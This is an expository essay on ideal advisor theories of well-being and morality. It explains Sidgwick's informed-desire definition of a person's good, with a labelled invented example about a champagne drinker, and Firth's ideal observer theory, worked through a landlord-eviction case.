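# Sidgwick on informed desire and Firth on the ideal observer, two sources of ideal advisor theories

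## How Sidgwick gets from actual desire to informed desire

According to ideal advisor theories of well-being, what is good for a person depends on what that person would want with full information, not on what they want now. These theories draw on two older definitions. Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900), a moral philosopher at Cambridge, defined a person's good in terms of informed desire. In 1952, the American philosopher Roderick Firth defined moral statements in terms of the reactions of an imagined observer.

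Sidgwick's main book, *The Methods of Ethics*, came out in 1874 and reached a seventh edition in 1907. It compares three ways of working out what to do: pursuing one's own happiness, following the moral rules of common sense, and promoting everyone's happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) places the book at the peak of classical utilitarianism, the tradition of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill.

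Philosophers distinguish what is good *for* a person from what has moral value. A gift to charity, for example, can be morally admirable and still leave the giver worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses a similar example. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick also distinguishes the force of "good" from that of "right". Someone who judges an action right accepts a command of reason to do it, while someone who judges a thing good finds it attractive but must still work out whether some other good is preferable.

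Sidgwick defines a person's good, and Firth defines moral rightness, by how a judge would react if improved in specified ways. Philosophers call this improvement idealization. For Sidgwick, the judge is the person whose good is in question, the improvement is foresight and vivid imagination, and the reaction is desire. Ben-Moshe explains the attraction of idealization for the moral case in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*. It allows value to depend on people's responses even though actual people, who fall short of the specified conditions, can still get it wrong.

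### From the desired to the desirable

Sidgwick gives the definition in Book I, chapter IX, section 3 of the *Methods*, where he turns to desire after rejecting the idea that "good" means "pleasant". Nobody calls a wine good merely because it is wholesome, and a jaded connoisseur can rank pictures that no longer give him much pleasure. Also, if "good" and "pleasant" meant the same, "pleasure is the good" would be an empty truism. Broad (1930), in *Five Types of Ethical Theory*, doubted that last argument, since a speaker may use a word correctly without knowing its true analysis.

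In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes held that a man calls whatever he desires good and whatever he hates evil. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), thinks that Sidgwick's answer to Hobbes may be the first in-depth discussion of the view that a person's good consists in getting what they want.

Sidgwick first sets aside what a man wants only as a means and what he wants out of benevolence, leaving what he desires for itself and for himself. He explains the second restriction in a footnote: people sometimes seem able to give up their own good for the greater good of others, and the definition should not prejudge whether that is reasonable. But devoted parents plausibly benefit, as Heathwood points out, when what they want for their children comes about, and the restriction excludes these desires along with every other desire for another person's good.

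The obvious objection to Hobbes is that people want things they know to be bad for them. Sidgwick mentions a man who wants champagne that is sure to disagree with him, and another who wants revenge when he knows that his true interest lies in reconciliation. The drinker knows about the after-effects, and when they arrive his aversion to them will be stronger than his desire for the wine ever was. But the bad effects, "though fore-seen are not fore-felt", so his idea of them is too faint to redirect his present desire.

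This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the mechanism. Let *d* be the strength of the drinker's desire for the drink, *a* the strength of the aversion he will feel to the after-effects when they come, and *v* how vividly he imagines them now, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as if already present). His resultant desire is then *d* − *v* × *a*. Suppose he is at a party where he can drink a bottle, have one glass, or have nothing, and he imagines the next morning at a third of its real force (*v* = 1/3).

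| Course (all numbers invented) | Pull now (*d*) | Aversion when it comes (*a*) | Resultant at *v* = 1/3 | Resultant at *v* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bottle | 6 | 9 | +3 | −3 |
| One glass | 3 | 1.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a third of full vividness, the bottle scores highest, by half a point. Once *v* passes 0.4, the single glass scores higher than the bottle, and at full vividness the bottle scores lowest. The drinker's beliefs about champagne stay the same throughout. Sidgwick gives no arithmetic, so simple subtraction is an assumption of the example. He does describe the result as a "hypothetical composition of impulsive forces", a phrase borrowed from mechanics, where several forces on one body combine into a single resultant.

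The champagne case does not by itself rule out an account based on actual desires. Heathwood considers someone who badly wants a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that they have developed an allergy to cherries. One could say that this person would not want the pie if fully informed. But one could also say, without idealizing their desires, that eating the pie is good in itself but bad all things considered, because it frustrates other actual desires, such as the desire not to feel sick. This second explanation works equally well for the champagne, so Sidgwick needs cases that cannot be explained by weighing actual desires against each other.

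Sidgwick's next example sets consequences aside and considers only what the desired thing is like when we get it. The Dead Sea apple of legend looks attractive but turns to ashes in the mouth. Few satisfactions are that bad, but many fall well short of what we expected, and Sidgwick observes that people sometimes foresee the disappointment even while they give in to the desire. He concludes that desire picks out only apparent good. People speak of greater and lesser goods, so if being good were the same as being desired, the strength of a desire would have to measure how good its object is, and a strongly desired apple would be a great good until it was tasted.

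Here too, someone who defends the actual-desire view has a possible reply. Heathwood reports the philosopher R. M. Hare's view that only desires for what is happening at the time of the desire count. On that view, the apple gives no benefit, because the desire for it has gone by the time the eater could enjoy it.

Strength of desire can also understate how good a person thinks something is. A prudent man curbs his desire for things he cannot get by his own effort, such as Sidgwick's examples of fine weather, perfect health, and great wealth or fame. He comes to desire perfect health less, though he still thinks it just as good.

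So Sidgwick replaces the desired with the *desirable*, and warns that the word need not mean what people ought to desire. He means what a person would desire if they judged it attainable by voluntary action and had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. The first condition lets perfect health count as desirable even for the man who has given up on it, and the second rules out the apple. The forecast must be emotional as well because, as the champagne example shows, a correct belief can leave desire unchanged.

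Broad distinguishes three possible meanings of "desirable". The purely positive sense is about what people in fact desire, the positively ideal sense is about what they would desire under ideal conditions, and the ethically ideal sense is about what is fit for them to desire. Sidgwick's definition uses the positively ideal sense.

### From the desirable to good on the whole

Even if the champagne tastes just as the drinker expected, it can be a bad choice because of what comes with it or after it. To define good on the whole, meaning what is best for a person once all accompaniments and consequences count, Sidgwick makes two changes. He considers only desires that lead to action, since a man can still find a result desirable while judging it imprudent to aim at. He also includes the consequences, so that my good on the whole might be what I would desire and seek if, when choosing, I foresaw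 and adequately imagined all the consequences of seeking it.

He then rejects this as insufficient. He agrees that rational conduct shows equal regard for all moments of conscious life, whenever they occur. But the fact that a man never regrets what he did does not prove that he acted for his good on the whole. Some conduct changes what people tend to desire, so that they prefer a lesser good to a greater one. He adds that people consider a man worse off, "even in this world", if nothing ever shakes him out of this state and he dies a contented pig.

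Thomas Carlyle had mocked the utilitarian emphasis on pleasure as a "philosophy of swine", and Mill had answered, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, by ranking pleasures by quality as well as by duration and intensity. Sidgwick uses his pig to make a different point, that the man's desires have changed to fit the life he leads, so his satisfaction with it is poor evidence. Nakano-Okuno (2011), in *Sidgwick and Contemporary Utilitarianism*, gives a more everyday case. Someone takes up drinking thinking only of the present satisfaction, becomes an alcoholic, and no longer desires the academic research that he would once have judged the most desirable thing in life. He could have foreseen at the outset everything that drinking would lead to and still found no later regret to put him off.

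Sidgwick's final formula meets this by making the person compare lives. As a biconditional it runs as follows.

> X is good on the whole for a person P at time *t* if and only if P would, at *t*, desire and seek X on the whole if P, at *t*, accurately foresaw and adequately realised in imagination all the consequences of every line of conduct open to P.

Each clause excludes something:

- "Would" excludes the desire P actually has as the final authority.
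- "At *t*" excludes the verdict of a later self whose wants the choice has altered.
- "And seek" excludes idle wishes. Fine weather remains desirable, but nobody can choose it.
- "On the whole" excludes the pull of any one impulse before the others have weighed against it.
- "Foresee accurately" excludes mistakes of fact, such as the ignorance of the allergy in the cherry-pie case.
- "Realise adequately in imagination" excludes the champagne drinker's bare knowledge.
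- "All the consequences" excludes a judgment on the taste of the wine alone.
- "All the different lines of conduct" excludes a judgment on the pig's life by someone who has never pictured the alternative.

The rejected formula already placed the imagining at the moment of choice. The final formula's last clause adds a comparison with every other course of action open to the person. Without that comparison, the emphasis on present desire would do little to answer the pig objection.

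Nakano-Okuno notes that Sidgwick's definition allows a person to take account of a future self and yet give that self's good less weight than present good. Someone might picture old age perfectly and still care about it half as much as about next week. The table above does not show this possibility, because it is based on the assumption that an aversion imagined at full vividness has its full strength. Elsewhere in the book, Sidgwick adds a separate principle of prudence, which requires equal treatment of one's present and future good.

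Sidgwick concedes that it is "somewhat paradoxical" to say that people commonly mean anything so elaborate by a man's good. But he finds the formula intelligible and admissible, and stresses that it consists entirely of facts, actual or hypothetical, with no dictate of reason. He still goes on to prefer a definition that refers to reason.

### Whether the definition of "desirable" is circular

The definition of the desirable given above left out a phrase. Sidgwick defines the desirable as what a person would desire "with strength proportioned to the degree of desirability" if they judged it attainable and could perfectly forecast what attaining it would be like, so the definition uses the term it is meant to define.

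If the phrase is a further condition on the desirer, the definition is circular. The desirer would have to match each desire to how desirable its object already was, so nobody could apply the definition without first knowing how desirable things are. Ben-Moshe states the general rule that a theorist of this kind cannot define the ideal conditions as those under which people get the right results.

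The phrase can also define a scale of desirability. A spring balance stretches in proportion to the weight on it, and someone could define "weight" as whatever the stretch measures. In the same way, a thing would count as more desirable the more strongly a person with a perfect forecast would desire it. The strength of the desire would then define the degree of desirability, so the account would not be circular. This reading fits Sidgwick's statement that the notion involves nothing but fact, and it fits the final formula, which omits the phrase.

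Nakano-Okuno rejects the scale reading. She agrees that the wording suggests comparing goods by the strength of informed desire, but argues that Sidgwick never does so, because he wants a standard that all rational beings would accept and one individual's desires cannot provide that. She cites his remark in the chapter's next section that he will not yet attempt to establish such a standard. But that remark concerns how to weigh the value of good conduct or character against other goods. It has less bearing on how one person's own goods compare with one another, and there the scale reading withstands her objection. The reading's drawback is that if the strength of informed desire settles how desirable a thing is, no informed desire can ever be too strong or too weak for its object.

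### Present desires that are already corrupt

That drawback matters when the desires themselves are defective. The formula gives the result Sidgwick wanted if it is applied to Nakano-Okuno's drinker before he starts drinking. He considers the scholar's life and the drinker's in full, and he chooses the scholar's because he still wants research more than anything. The formula does not separately count the contentment he would later feel as an alcoholic.

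Years later, the formula's "now" refers to a time when drink has changed the alcoholic's desires. He compares the same two kinds of life with the same perfect foresight, but with the desires he has left. Vividly imagining the scholar's life may revive his old ambition, in which case information has repaired the damage. If it does not, the formula makes drinking his good on the whole. Sidgwick held that a man is worse off for never being roused from such a state, but the formula cannot imply this about a man whom even full information would not rouse.

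Heathwood gives reason to doubt that full information would always correct misguided desires. He takes up John Rawls's example of a talented man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass in park squares, and finds it hard to see why full and vivid information must extinguish such a desire in every case. He also reports a suspicion that theorists who are sure it would are unconsciously defining the idealization so that it removes desires for things that are not good to get. In that case, some things would be good or bad for people independently of desire, and the definition would not explain what makes them so.

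Sidgwick's description of corruption raises the same suspicion. He writes that corrupting conduct makes men "desire their lesser good more than their greater". He may mean that a man's greater good is what he would have desired, if fully informed, before he was corrupted. But then Sidgwick needs a reason to trust the earlier desires over the later ones, and his formula doesn't provide one. Someone whose upbringing corrupted their desires from infancy also has no better earlier desires to appeal to. If Sidgwick means anything else by the greater good, facts about what a man would desire are not enough to determine what his good is.

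The philosopher Connie Rosati later raised a related objection to full-information theories, which define a person's good by what they would want if fully informed. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, by Beaulieu, presents her objection as follows: such theories identify a person with her current motivations, and so cannot properly address the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals belong among her motivations, even when they conflict with the rest. This reply helps with the case of an alcoholic who still wishes he were someone who cared about research, but not with that of the contented pig, who no longer has any such ideal.

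## Whether Sidgwick accepted the informed-desire definition

Sidgwick calls the final formula "intelligible and admissible" because he thinks it states precisely what people already mean more vaguely. He also thinks reflective people normally come to have a calm, comprehensive desire for something like the good it describes. But he thinks a definition that mentions reason is closer to common sense. When he returns to the subject in Book III, he writes of what it is reasonable for an individual to desire, considering his own existence alone.

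### From fact to reason

The informed-desire formula has an ideal element, since nobody has perfect foresight, but Sidgwick calls that element "entirely interpretable in terms of fact". Someone who knew enough psychology could work out what the champagne drinker would want with full foresight without making any value judgments.

This definition still leaves some room for "ought". In a footnote to the sixth edition of *The Methods of Ethics* (1901), Sidgwick adds that once a man adopts his good on the whole as his end, he ought to take the fittest means to it. But if someone correctly tells the drinker that with full foresight he would want a single glass, and he replies that he doesn't care, the definition implies only that the single glass is his good, not that he ought to make his good his end.

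Sidgwick thinks that people ordinarily see their own good as having a stronger claim on them than the informed-desire definition implies. He follows Joseph Butler, the eighteenth-century bishop and moral philosopher, who held that reasonable self-love and conscience have authority over a person's other impulses. For Sidgwick, the calm desire for one's good on the whole has this kind of authority. If a craving conflicts with this desire, it is a dictate of reason to aim at one's good.

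Sidgwick leaves this dictate implicit, since someone who says a holiday would be good for him does not seem to be giving himself an order. He prefers the following definition.

> X is ultimately good on the whole for a person P if and only if P would practically desire X if P's desires were in harmony with reason and only P's own existence were considered.

The first definition describes what someone would desire in a certain state of knowledge and imagination, and the second describes what they would desire if their desires were as reason requires. Hurka (2003) points out in *Moore in the Middle* that Sidgwick thinks of reason as a faculty whose dictates use the concept "ought", so the second definition in effect makes a person's good what that person ought to desire. "Ought" is also the only normative concept that Sidgwick treats as irreducible, according to Hurka in *Common Themes from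 Sidgwick to Ewing*. The word "reason" in the second definition therefore can't be translated into statements of fact, and the definition no longer reduces value to fact. It isn't circular, though, because Sidgwick explains "good" by "ought" and not the other way round. In Broad's terms, Sidgwick has moved from the positively ideal sense of "desirable" to the ethically ideal one.

This helps with the alcoholic whose desires would not change if he were fully informed. Those desires may still be out of harmony with reason, so Sidgwick can now say that the man is worse off for having them. But Sidgwick must still explain what reason requires, which the definition does not specify.

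The new definition has its own difficulty, because people cannot shed irrational desires at will, and in the strict ethical sense a person ought to do only what he can do. Sidgwick saw this, and in earlier editions he explained that he was using "ought" in a wider sense, in which it only connotes an ideal or standard. Hurka doubts that this wider sense is distinct from "good". If saying that a person ought to have a desire just means that the desire meets an ideal, it is hard to see how this differs from calling the desire good, which would make the definition of "good" circular. Hurka does credit the definition with one clear success. It allows fine weather to count as good, because people can wish for things that nobody can bring about.

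### One's own good and good without qualification

The preferred definition contains the restriction "considering P's own existence alone". Sidgwick defines good in general by changing only that part. He defines ultimate good, without reference to whose good it is, as what he would desire and seek as a rational being if he had "an equal concern for all existence". He thinks people take this wider point of view when they call conduct good in itself, apart from its consequences.

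Hurka concludes that Sidgwick did not have the modern concept of well-being. He reads "my good" as the part of the good that is located in me. Darwall (2000), in *Sidgwick, Concern, and the Good*, interprets Sidgwick as holding that a person's good is a normative concept that bears on that person's own choices. Darwall himself proposes that a person's good is what one should want for that person in so far as one cares about them. Sidgwick's preferred definition favours Hurka's reading, because "considering my own existence alone" limits which part of the world counts and doesn't mention benefit. But Hurka and Darwall agree that the concept is normative, which is enough to separate it from the informed-desire formula.

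In Book III, chapter XIV, Sidgwick argues that what people ought rationally to desire is pleasant consciousness. The main rival view is that knowledge, freedom and virtue are also good in themselves. Sidgwick grants that a man may prefer knowing a painful truth to half-believing a comfortable fiction, but he argues that the man prefers a relation between his mind and the facts, not the conscious state of knowing. If the man later discovered that the "truth" was false, he would think his preference mistaken, although his experience at the time would have been the same.

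Sidgwick then asks readers to consider, "in a cool hour", whether such relations matter apart from the happiness they bring to sentient beings. He thinks they do not. As further support, he argues that common sense values knowledge, beauty and the rest roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. He admits that this argument cannot be completely cogent, since several cultivated people disagree.

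The example of the truth-lover shows why Sidgwick's choice of definition matters. Suppose the man foresees and vividly imagines both lives and still wants to know the truth for himself. On the informed-desire formula, knowing it is then part of his good, however little pleasure it brings. Sidgwick's hedonism implies that it is good for him only as far as it adds to happiness. To hold both views, Sidgwick would have to claim that no fully informed person wants anything but pleasant consciousness, and his own examples make that hard to believe. The definition in terms of reason avoids this problem, because a fully informed person can still have a desire that reason does not support.

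If pleasant consciousness is the only ultimate good, as Sidgwick's hedonism holds, the contented pig's life is worse for him only if another life open to him would have been happier. Sidgwick treats each person as the final judge of how desirable a feeling is while feeling it, so the pig's judgment of his own contentment stands, but he has no such authority over pleasures he has never had. According to Shaver's *Sidgwick on Pleasure*, Sidgwick takes pleasures to be feelings that *appear desirable* as feelings, so even his account of pleasure does not rely on what someone happens to desire.

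### When the passage entered the book

The informed-desire definition does not appear in chapter IX of the first edition (1874), where section 3 deals with how judging an action good differs from judging it right, or in the supplement of changes that Sidgwick published in 1877 for owners of that edition. In his preface to the third edition (1884), he lists chapter IX of Book I among the chapters with the most important clarifying changes, but he does not describe them. Hurka cites the fourth edition (1890) for Sidgwick's rejection of the informed-desire view, so some version of the passage was in the book by then.

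The familiar wording of the informed-desire definition is in the sixth edition of *The Methods of Ethics*, published in 1901 after Sidgwick's death. The fifth edition, from 1893, has a shorter formula in a different context. According to the sixth edition's preface, Sidgwick had revised the text as far as page 276, and chapter IX was among the chapters he altered. The definition is on pages 109 to 113, so Sidgwick rewrote it himself.

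| | 1893 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point of section 3 | Rejects actual desire, then turns at once to impulses "in harmony with my reason" | Hobbes's view that good is whatever a man desires |
| Whose view informed desire is | That of people who identify the desirable with the desired | One that Sidgwick builds up himself |
| How consequences count | Each pulls as strongly as it would if actually experienced | Each is "adequately realised in imagination" |
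| As an account of what people mean | "surely paradoxical" | "somewhat paradoxical" |
| The definition in terms of reason | What "my ultimate good" must mean | "more in accordance with common sense" |

The row on consequences bears on whether a person can discount the future. In the 1893 version, a pain due in thirty years would affect the person now as strongly as if it had already arrived. This rules out discounting a perfectly imagined future, which Nakano-Okuno found possible under the later wording.

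The other rows suggest that Sidgwick had become more favourable to the informed-desire view. But he was already partly favourable in 1893, when he found much in the view "true and important" and said that satisfying any desire is good as far as it goes, a remark missing from the 1901 text. Still, Hurka's statement that Sidgwick "immediately rejected" the definition as insufficiently normative fits the 1893 edition better than the later ones. By 1901, Sidgwick allowed the informed-desire definition but preferred another. We cannot tell from the two texts whether he had changed his mind or only his presentation.

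### Weakness of will and the point about authority

Later philosophers, including John Rawls and Richard Brandt, took up the idea that informed desire determines a person's good. Shaver (1997), in *Sidgwick's false friends*, argues that many of them mistook a view Sidgwick criticised for his own. Sobel's (1997) reply gives the philosophers on Shaver's list as Rawls, Brandt, Stephen Darwall, James Griffin, J. David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Sobel himself. Hurka notes that J. B. Schneewind and Derek Parfit had already recognised that Sidgwick rejected the view. Shaver is right that the informed-desire definition was not Sidgwick's final view, but Sidgwick did call it admissible, so these philosophers were at least borrowing a definition he had allowed.

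Shaver also thinks that Sidgwick had good reason for his criticism. People sometimes act against their own judgment of what is best, and full information does not prevent this weakness of will. A drinker who foresees and imagines all the consequences might recognise that one glass would be best for him and still drink the bottle. Sobel quotes Shaver as holding that what someone would do in that condition seems to be neither their good nor what they had reason to do.

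Sobel replies that the theory is based on the informed person's desires, not their choices. The weak-willed drinker prefers the single glass but fails to act on his preference, so his preference can still be a reliable guide to his good. The objection would work only if choosing something were the same as preferring it, and few philosophers now think it is.

Sobel's reply defends the modern theories better than it defends Sidgwick's formula. That formula identifies a man's good with what he would "desire *and seek*" once all his impulses had combined, so if the informed drinker's craving wins, drinking seems to be his good. Sobel's reply therefore requires a small change to the formula, so that a man's good depends on which of the lives open to him he would prefer if informed, whether or not he would act on that preference. This change removes Shaver's problem.

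Sobel considers another possible worry, that a person's most intense desire may differ from the calm desire Sidgwick had in mind. He suggests that the theory could count only informed desires that are stable over time. Or it could ask what the informed person would want their uninformed self to want, as Peter Railton's version does. (Railton is not on Shaver's list.)

Neither suggestion explains why the chosen desire has authority. The alcoholic's desire for drink may be stable, and with full information he might be glad for his uninformed self to share it. Even when stability picks out the right desire, as it probably does for the champagne drinker, its lasting does not show that he ought to follow it. Sidgwick mentions the conflicting desire to say when the dictate of reason applies. The dictate would apply just as much to someone who felt the conflict and never gave in, so it would remain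 even if the problem of weak will were solved.

Sobel could answer that the theory need not explain authority. He says its goal is to explain what makes the lives of ordinary, uninformed people go better or worse, and whether they ought to pursue what is good for them could be a separate question. Sidgwick has little to say against this. He appeals to common sense but gives no case in which the final formula gets a person's good wrong. According to Shaver's *Sidgwick's Minimal Metaethics* (2000), this is typical of Sidgwick, who finds faults in particular analyses of ethical terms, does not claim to defeat every possible one, and sometimes admits that a future analysis might succeed.

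The authority itself may also have limits. Darwall argues that Sidgwick's defence of prudence cannot convince anyone who lacks concern for himself. The drinker who is unmoved by what he would want with full foresight could be unmoved by the dictate of reason too, and Sidgwick would have to show that the drinker was making a mistake.

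## How Firth's ideal observer works

Sidgwick's formula is about what is good for one person, so it can give different answers for different people. Roderick Firth wanted an account of right and wrong, where people usually expect one answer for everybody. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), he asked whether a moral statement could be about someone's reactions and still be true or false no matter who makes it.

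### Reactions without relativism

Suppose a landlord evicts a tenant, who is four months behind on the rent, so that his own daughter can have the flat. The daughter's aunt says this was right, and the tenant's neighbour says it was wrong. On a simple theory that ties morality to feelings, the aunt means that she approves of the eviction, and the neighbour means that he disapproves. Both statements are then true, and the two do not disagree about anything.

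Firth calls such theories relativistic. Campbell (2018) explains in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* that Firth means they essentially contain egocentric terms, words such as "I" whose meaning varies with the speaker. An absolutist theory contains no egocentric terms, but it can still allow exceptions to moral rules.

Ben-Moshe quotes Firth's general formula for ethical terms. Applied to "right", it comes to this:

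> "x is right" means that any ideal observer would react to x in way R under conditions C.

The formula does not mention the speaker. It is also a dispositional analysis, like the definition of "soluble" as "would dissolve in water". Sugar in a sealed jar is soluble even if it never gets wet, and an act can be right even if no ideal observer exists. Firth's claim is about how an ideal observer would react if there were one. The word "would" is essential because, if there are no ideal observers, "every ideal observer approves of x" and "every ideal observer disapproves of x" are both trivially true of every act. According to Jaśtal (2007), in *Teoria idealnego obserwatora a problem relatywizmu*, Firth consciously drew on the theory of knowledge, where philosophers had used a hypothetical observer to explain how knowledge can be objective.

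*Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues in Firth's defence that these two features together allow genuine disagreement. The aunt and the neighbour are now making incompatible claims about the same hypothetical beings, so at most one of them is right.

David Hume and Adam Smith are usually named as predecessors of Firth's theory. Hume noticed that sympathy weakens with distance, so people who judged only from their own position would keep contradicting one another. He thought they avoid this by taking up a more general point of view. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith held that a person's feelings are proper when an impartial spectator, imagining himself in that person's place, would come to share them. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, notes that philosophers still dispute whether either man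 held an ideal observer theory. On Ben-Moshe's reading, Smith's spectator develops from ordinary people's experience of judging others and being judged. Firth's observer is much further from ordinary people, and Firth wrote that any plausible description of the observer would be "a partial description of God".

### How Firth chooses the traits

Firth bases the observer's traits on what people already do when they want to judge well. For example, they disqualify themselves from some moral questions because they cannot properly imagine the facts. Firth takes each trait that people treat as making someone a better judge and extends it to its limit. He does not describe the observer as wise or just, since that would be using moral terms to explain moral terms. In a passage that Kawall quotes, Richard Brandt, a critic of the theory, credits it with explaining why people value the advice of knowledgeable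 and impartial friends, and why they drop earlier opinions of their own that they think reflect self-interest.

Firth does not list kindness among the ideal observer's characteristics. He was "not inclined to think that a man is necessarily a better moral judge" for being loving or compassionate, however superior he might be as a person. He thought these virtues help someone judge only by contributing knowledge and disinterestedness, which the observer already has. R. M. Hare later cited Firth when describing the ideal observer as equally benevolent to everyone affected, which Campbell points out is a mistake. Firth does not stipulate that his observer is concerned for anyone, unlike Sidgwick's rational being, who had "an equal concern for all existence".

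The reaction R has to be something that a psychologist could describe without moral terms, such as a feeling of approval or a desire. If R were a moral belief, such as the belief that the eviction was right, then "the eviction was right" would mean that any ideal observer would believe that the eviction was right, and nobody could understand what the observer believes without already understanding "right". Rönnedal (2015), in *The Ideal Observer Theory and Motivational Internalism*, uses a version in which R is a want, so that something ought to be the case if and only if every ideal observer wants it to be the case.

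### The six traits

**Omniscience about non-moral facts.** The ideal observer knows every non-moral fact. It knows that the landlord told the tenant in the spring that the rent could wait, which the aunt does not know, and that Ruth needs the flat to get away from a violent partner, which the neighbour does not know. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, explains non-moral facts as those that a person can know without thereby knowing their moral status. If the observer's knowledge included moral facts, the analysis would be circular.

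Firth thought an ideal observer had to know everything, though this seems excessive for judging an eviction. He held that a fact is relevant if knowing it would change an ideal observer's reaction, so defining the observer as someone who knows the relevant facts would be circular. Brandt suggested instead counting a fact as relevant if it would change the reaction of a disinterested, dispassionate and otherwise normal person. Firth replied with a counterexample in which someone knows that a man and a woman are unmarried but not that they are engaged. Learning that the man has married another woman does not change this person's reaction, so the marriage counts as irrelevant under Brandt's test, even though it breaks a promise.

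Campbell repairs Brandt's test by running it with the facts in every possible order, which checks each fact against every combination of the others. The marriage changes the reaction of someone who knows about the engagement, so it now counts as relevant. The repair succeeds but makes little difference to the theory's verdicts. A fact that never changes the reaction, whatever else the observer knows, will not change it when added to all the relevant facts. So Campbell's test yields an observer who reacts exactly as an omniscient one would, at least if the number of facts is finite.

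Firth's observer is **omnipercipient**, which means that he can visualise all the facts, and the consequences of every possible act, as vividly as if he were perceiving them. Both disputants know that the tenant and his two children will have to move into a hostel, but the aunt, who has sat up with Ruth, pictures Ruth's nights vividly and the hostel hardly at all. Sidgwick's champagne drinker similarly failed to picture his own next morning vividly. Firth mentions the view that people fail to treat strangers like brothers largely because they cannot imagine strangers' joys and sorrows vividly enough. Campbell objects that someone could imagine these feelings without caring about them, and that doing so might only help a vindictive observer understand how to hurt people.

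**Disinterestedness.** The aunt also wants Ruth to have the flat because she is Ruth. Jaśtal sets out how Firth defines this kind of interest without moral terms. An *essentially particular* property is one that nobody can define without a proper name or an egocentric term, such as the property of benefiting Ruth. A person has a particular interest in something if:

- they desire it;
- they believe that it has an essentially particular property; and
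- they would desire it less, or not at all, if they did not believe this.

The aunt's desire for the eviction meets all three conditions. A disinterested observer's reactions are free of such interests. He can still want people in danger to have somewhere to live, because that desire does not depend on who they are.

This definition rules out favouritism towards individuals, but not towards kinds of people. Someone who wants landlords to win against tenants, whoever they are, has no particular interest in Firth's sense. Neither does someone who wants one race to do better than another, if he can describe the races in general terms. Firth has to rely on the observer's knowledge and imagination to remove desires like these.

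**Dispassionateness.** The neighbour has hated the landlord ever since they quarrelled over a fence. The ideal observer cannot feel personal hatred like this, or jealousy, self-love or any other emotion directed at particular individuals as such. Firth has already ruled out desires of this kind.

Jonathan Harrison objected in 1971 that this kind of impartiality takes a moral question for granted. It assumes that the observer should react in the same way to two situations that differ only in which individuals are involved, but on Firth's theory only the observer's reactions could settle whether he should. Firth's method lets him reply that people do in fact distrust judges with personal ties, without claiming that they ought to. Taliaferro adds that philosophers disagree about whether impartiality is morally desirable, which suggests that calling someone impartial is not simply a way of calling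 him morally ideal.

The ideal observer is consistent, meaning that it reacts to the same act in the same way on every occasion. The aunt is not. On Sunday, after meeting the tenant's children, she thinks the eviction was wrong, but by Tuesday she thinks it was right again, although she has learned nothing new. This consistency is not logical, because feelings do not contradict each other as statements do.

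**Normality in other respects.** A being with the other five traits might still not care whether anyone has a home. Firth therefore makes the observer a normal human being in every other way, so that he reacts with human emotions. This requirement is hard to reconcile with omniscience. Brandt pointed out that a being who knew everything could never be surprised, disappointed or anxious, so his emotional life might be very unlike ours. According to Jaśtal, supporters of the theory also seem to assume that "normal" means much the same thing in every culture and period.

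The ideal observer of the eviction knows about both the promise and the violence, pictures the hostel as clearly as Ruth's nights, and neither favours nor resents anyone involved. We cannot infer his reaction from this description, so Firth's analysis specifies what would make the aunt or the neighbour right without settling which of them is.

### If two ideal observers disagreed

If one ideal observer were moved more by the landlord's broken promise and another by the danger to Ruth, the eviction would be neither right nor wrong, because Firth's formula requires *any* ideal observer to react in the same way. The aunt and the neighbour would still genuinely disagree, since their claims could not both be true, but both would be mistaken.

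Brandt pressed this problem in 1955. According to Jaśtal, Brandt cited anthropological and psychological research to argue that people from different cultures might react differently even with the same information and no personal stake. In practice, Brandt thought, a speaker means something like "if I were an ideal observer, I would approve". But this reading brings back the egocentric term that Firth had removed.

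Firth replied in the same year that no such research could show that ideal observers would disagree. Researchers study actual people, who lack full knowledge, have personal interests and fail to understand one another. Nobody can rule out that these failings explain all their moral disagreements.

This is a good reply to anyone who claims to have proved that ideal observers would disagree, but it gives no reason to think that they would agree. Jaśtal discusses the fear of death and suffering, an example from Włodzimierz Galewicz. Normal people have this fear to different degrees, which plausibly affects their moral reactions. If Firth specified the correct degree, he would seem to be making a moral judgment of his own. On Jaśtal's reading, Firth would answer that full information, vivid imagination and impartiality would bring everyone's fear to the same level. That is a large psychological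 assumption, and it is made larger by the definition of disinterestedness, which also allows ideal observers to start with different general preferences, such as for liberty over security.

Later supporters of the theory differ on whether ideal observers would all agree. Thomas Carson allowed in 1984 that they might disagree, while Taliaferro argued in 1988 that there was no reason to suppose they would. Carson also described an intermediate position, which Ben-Moshe quotes, for the case where all ideal observers have the same attitudes on some moral issues but not on others. This seems the most plausible position, since it is easier to believe that all ideal observers would condemn torture for fun than that they would all agree about Ruth's flat.

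### Whether anyone can know the observer's reactions

Even if all ideal observers would agree, people would still have to find out what those observers would agree on. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argues that people cannot anticipate the reactions of a being who knows every subtle and long-term effect of what they do. They would disagree about the observer's view just as they disagree about those effects, so appealing to the observer would not give them a common standard. Linda Zagzebski similarly doubts that anyone can imagine how they would respond if they were omniscient and omnipercipient.

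Kawall answers that people need only predict the observer's reactions, not share his point of view. We can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation ourselves. Firth also never told people to imagine being the observer when they make decisions. He was explaining what makes moral statements true. People can use any method that reliably leads to true ones, including talking to others who can see biases that people miss in themselves. People do not need certainty either, since most philosophers no longer think knowledge requires it.

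Kawall sees no reason to take seriously the possibility that the observer's view of a white lie would depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. As evidence, he suggests looking at admirable people, such as Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and set up a house for the homeless in New York in 1933. She knew a great deal about poverty, and Kawall observes that she did not seem to consider the motion of distant comets when deciding what to do.

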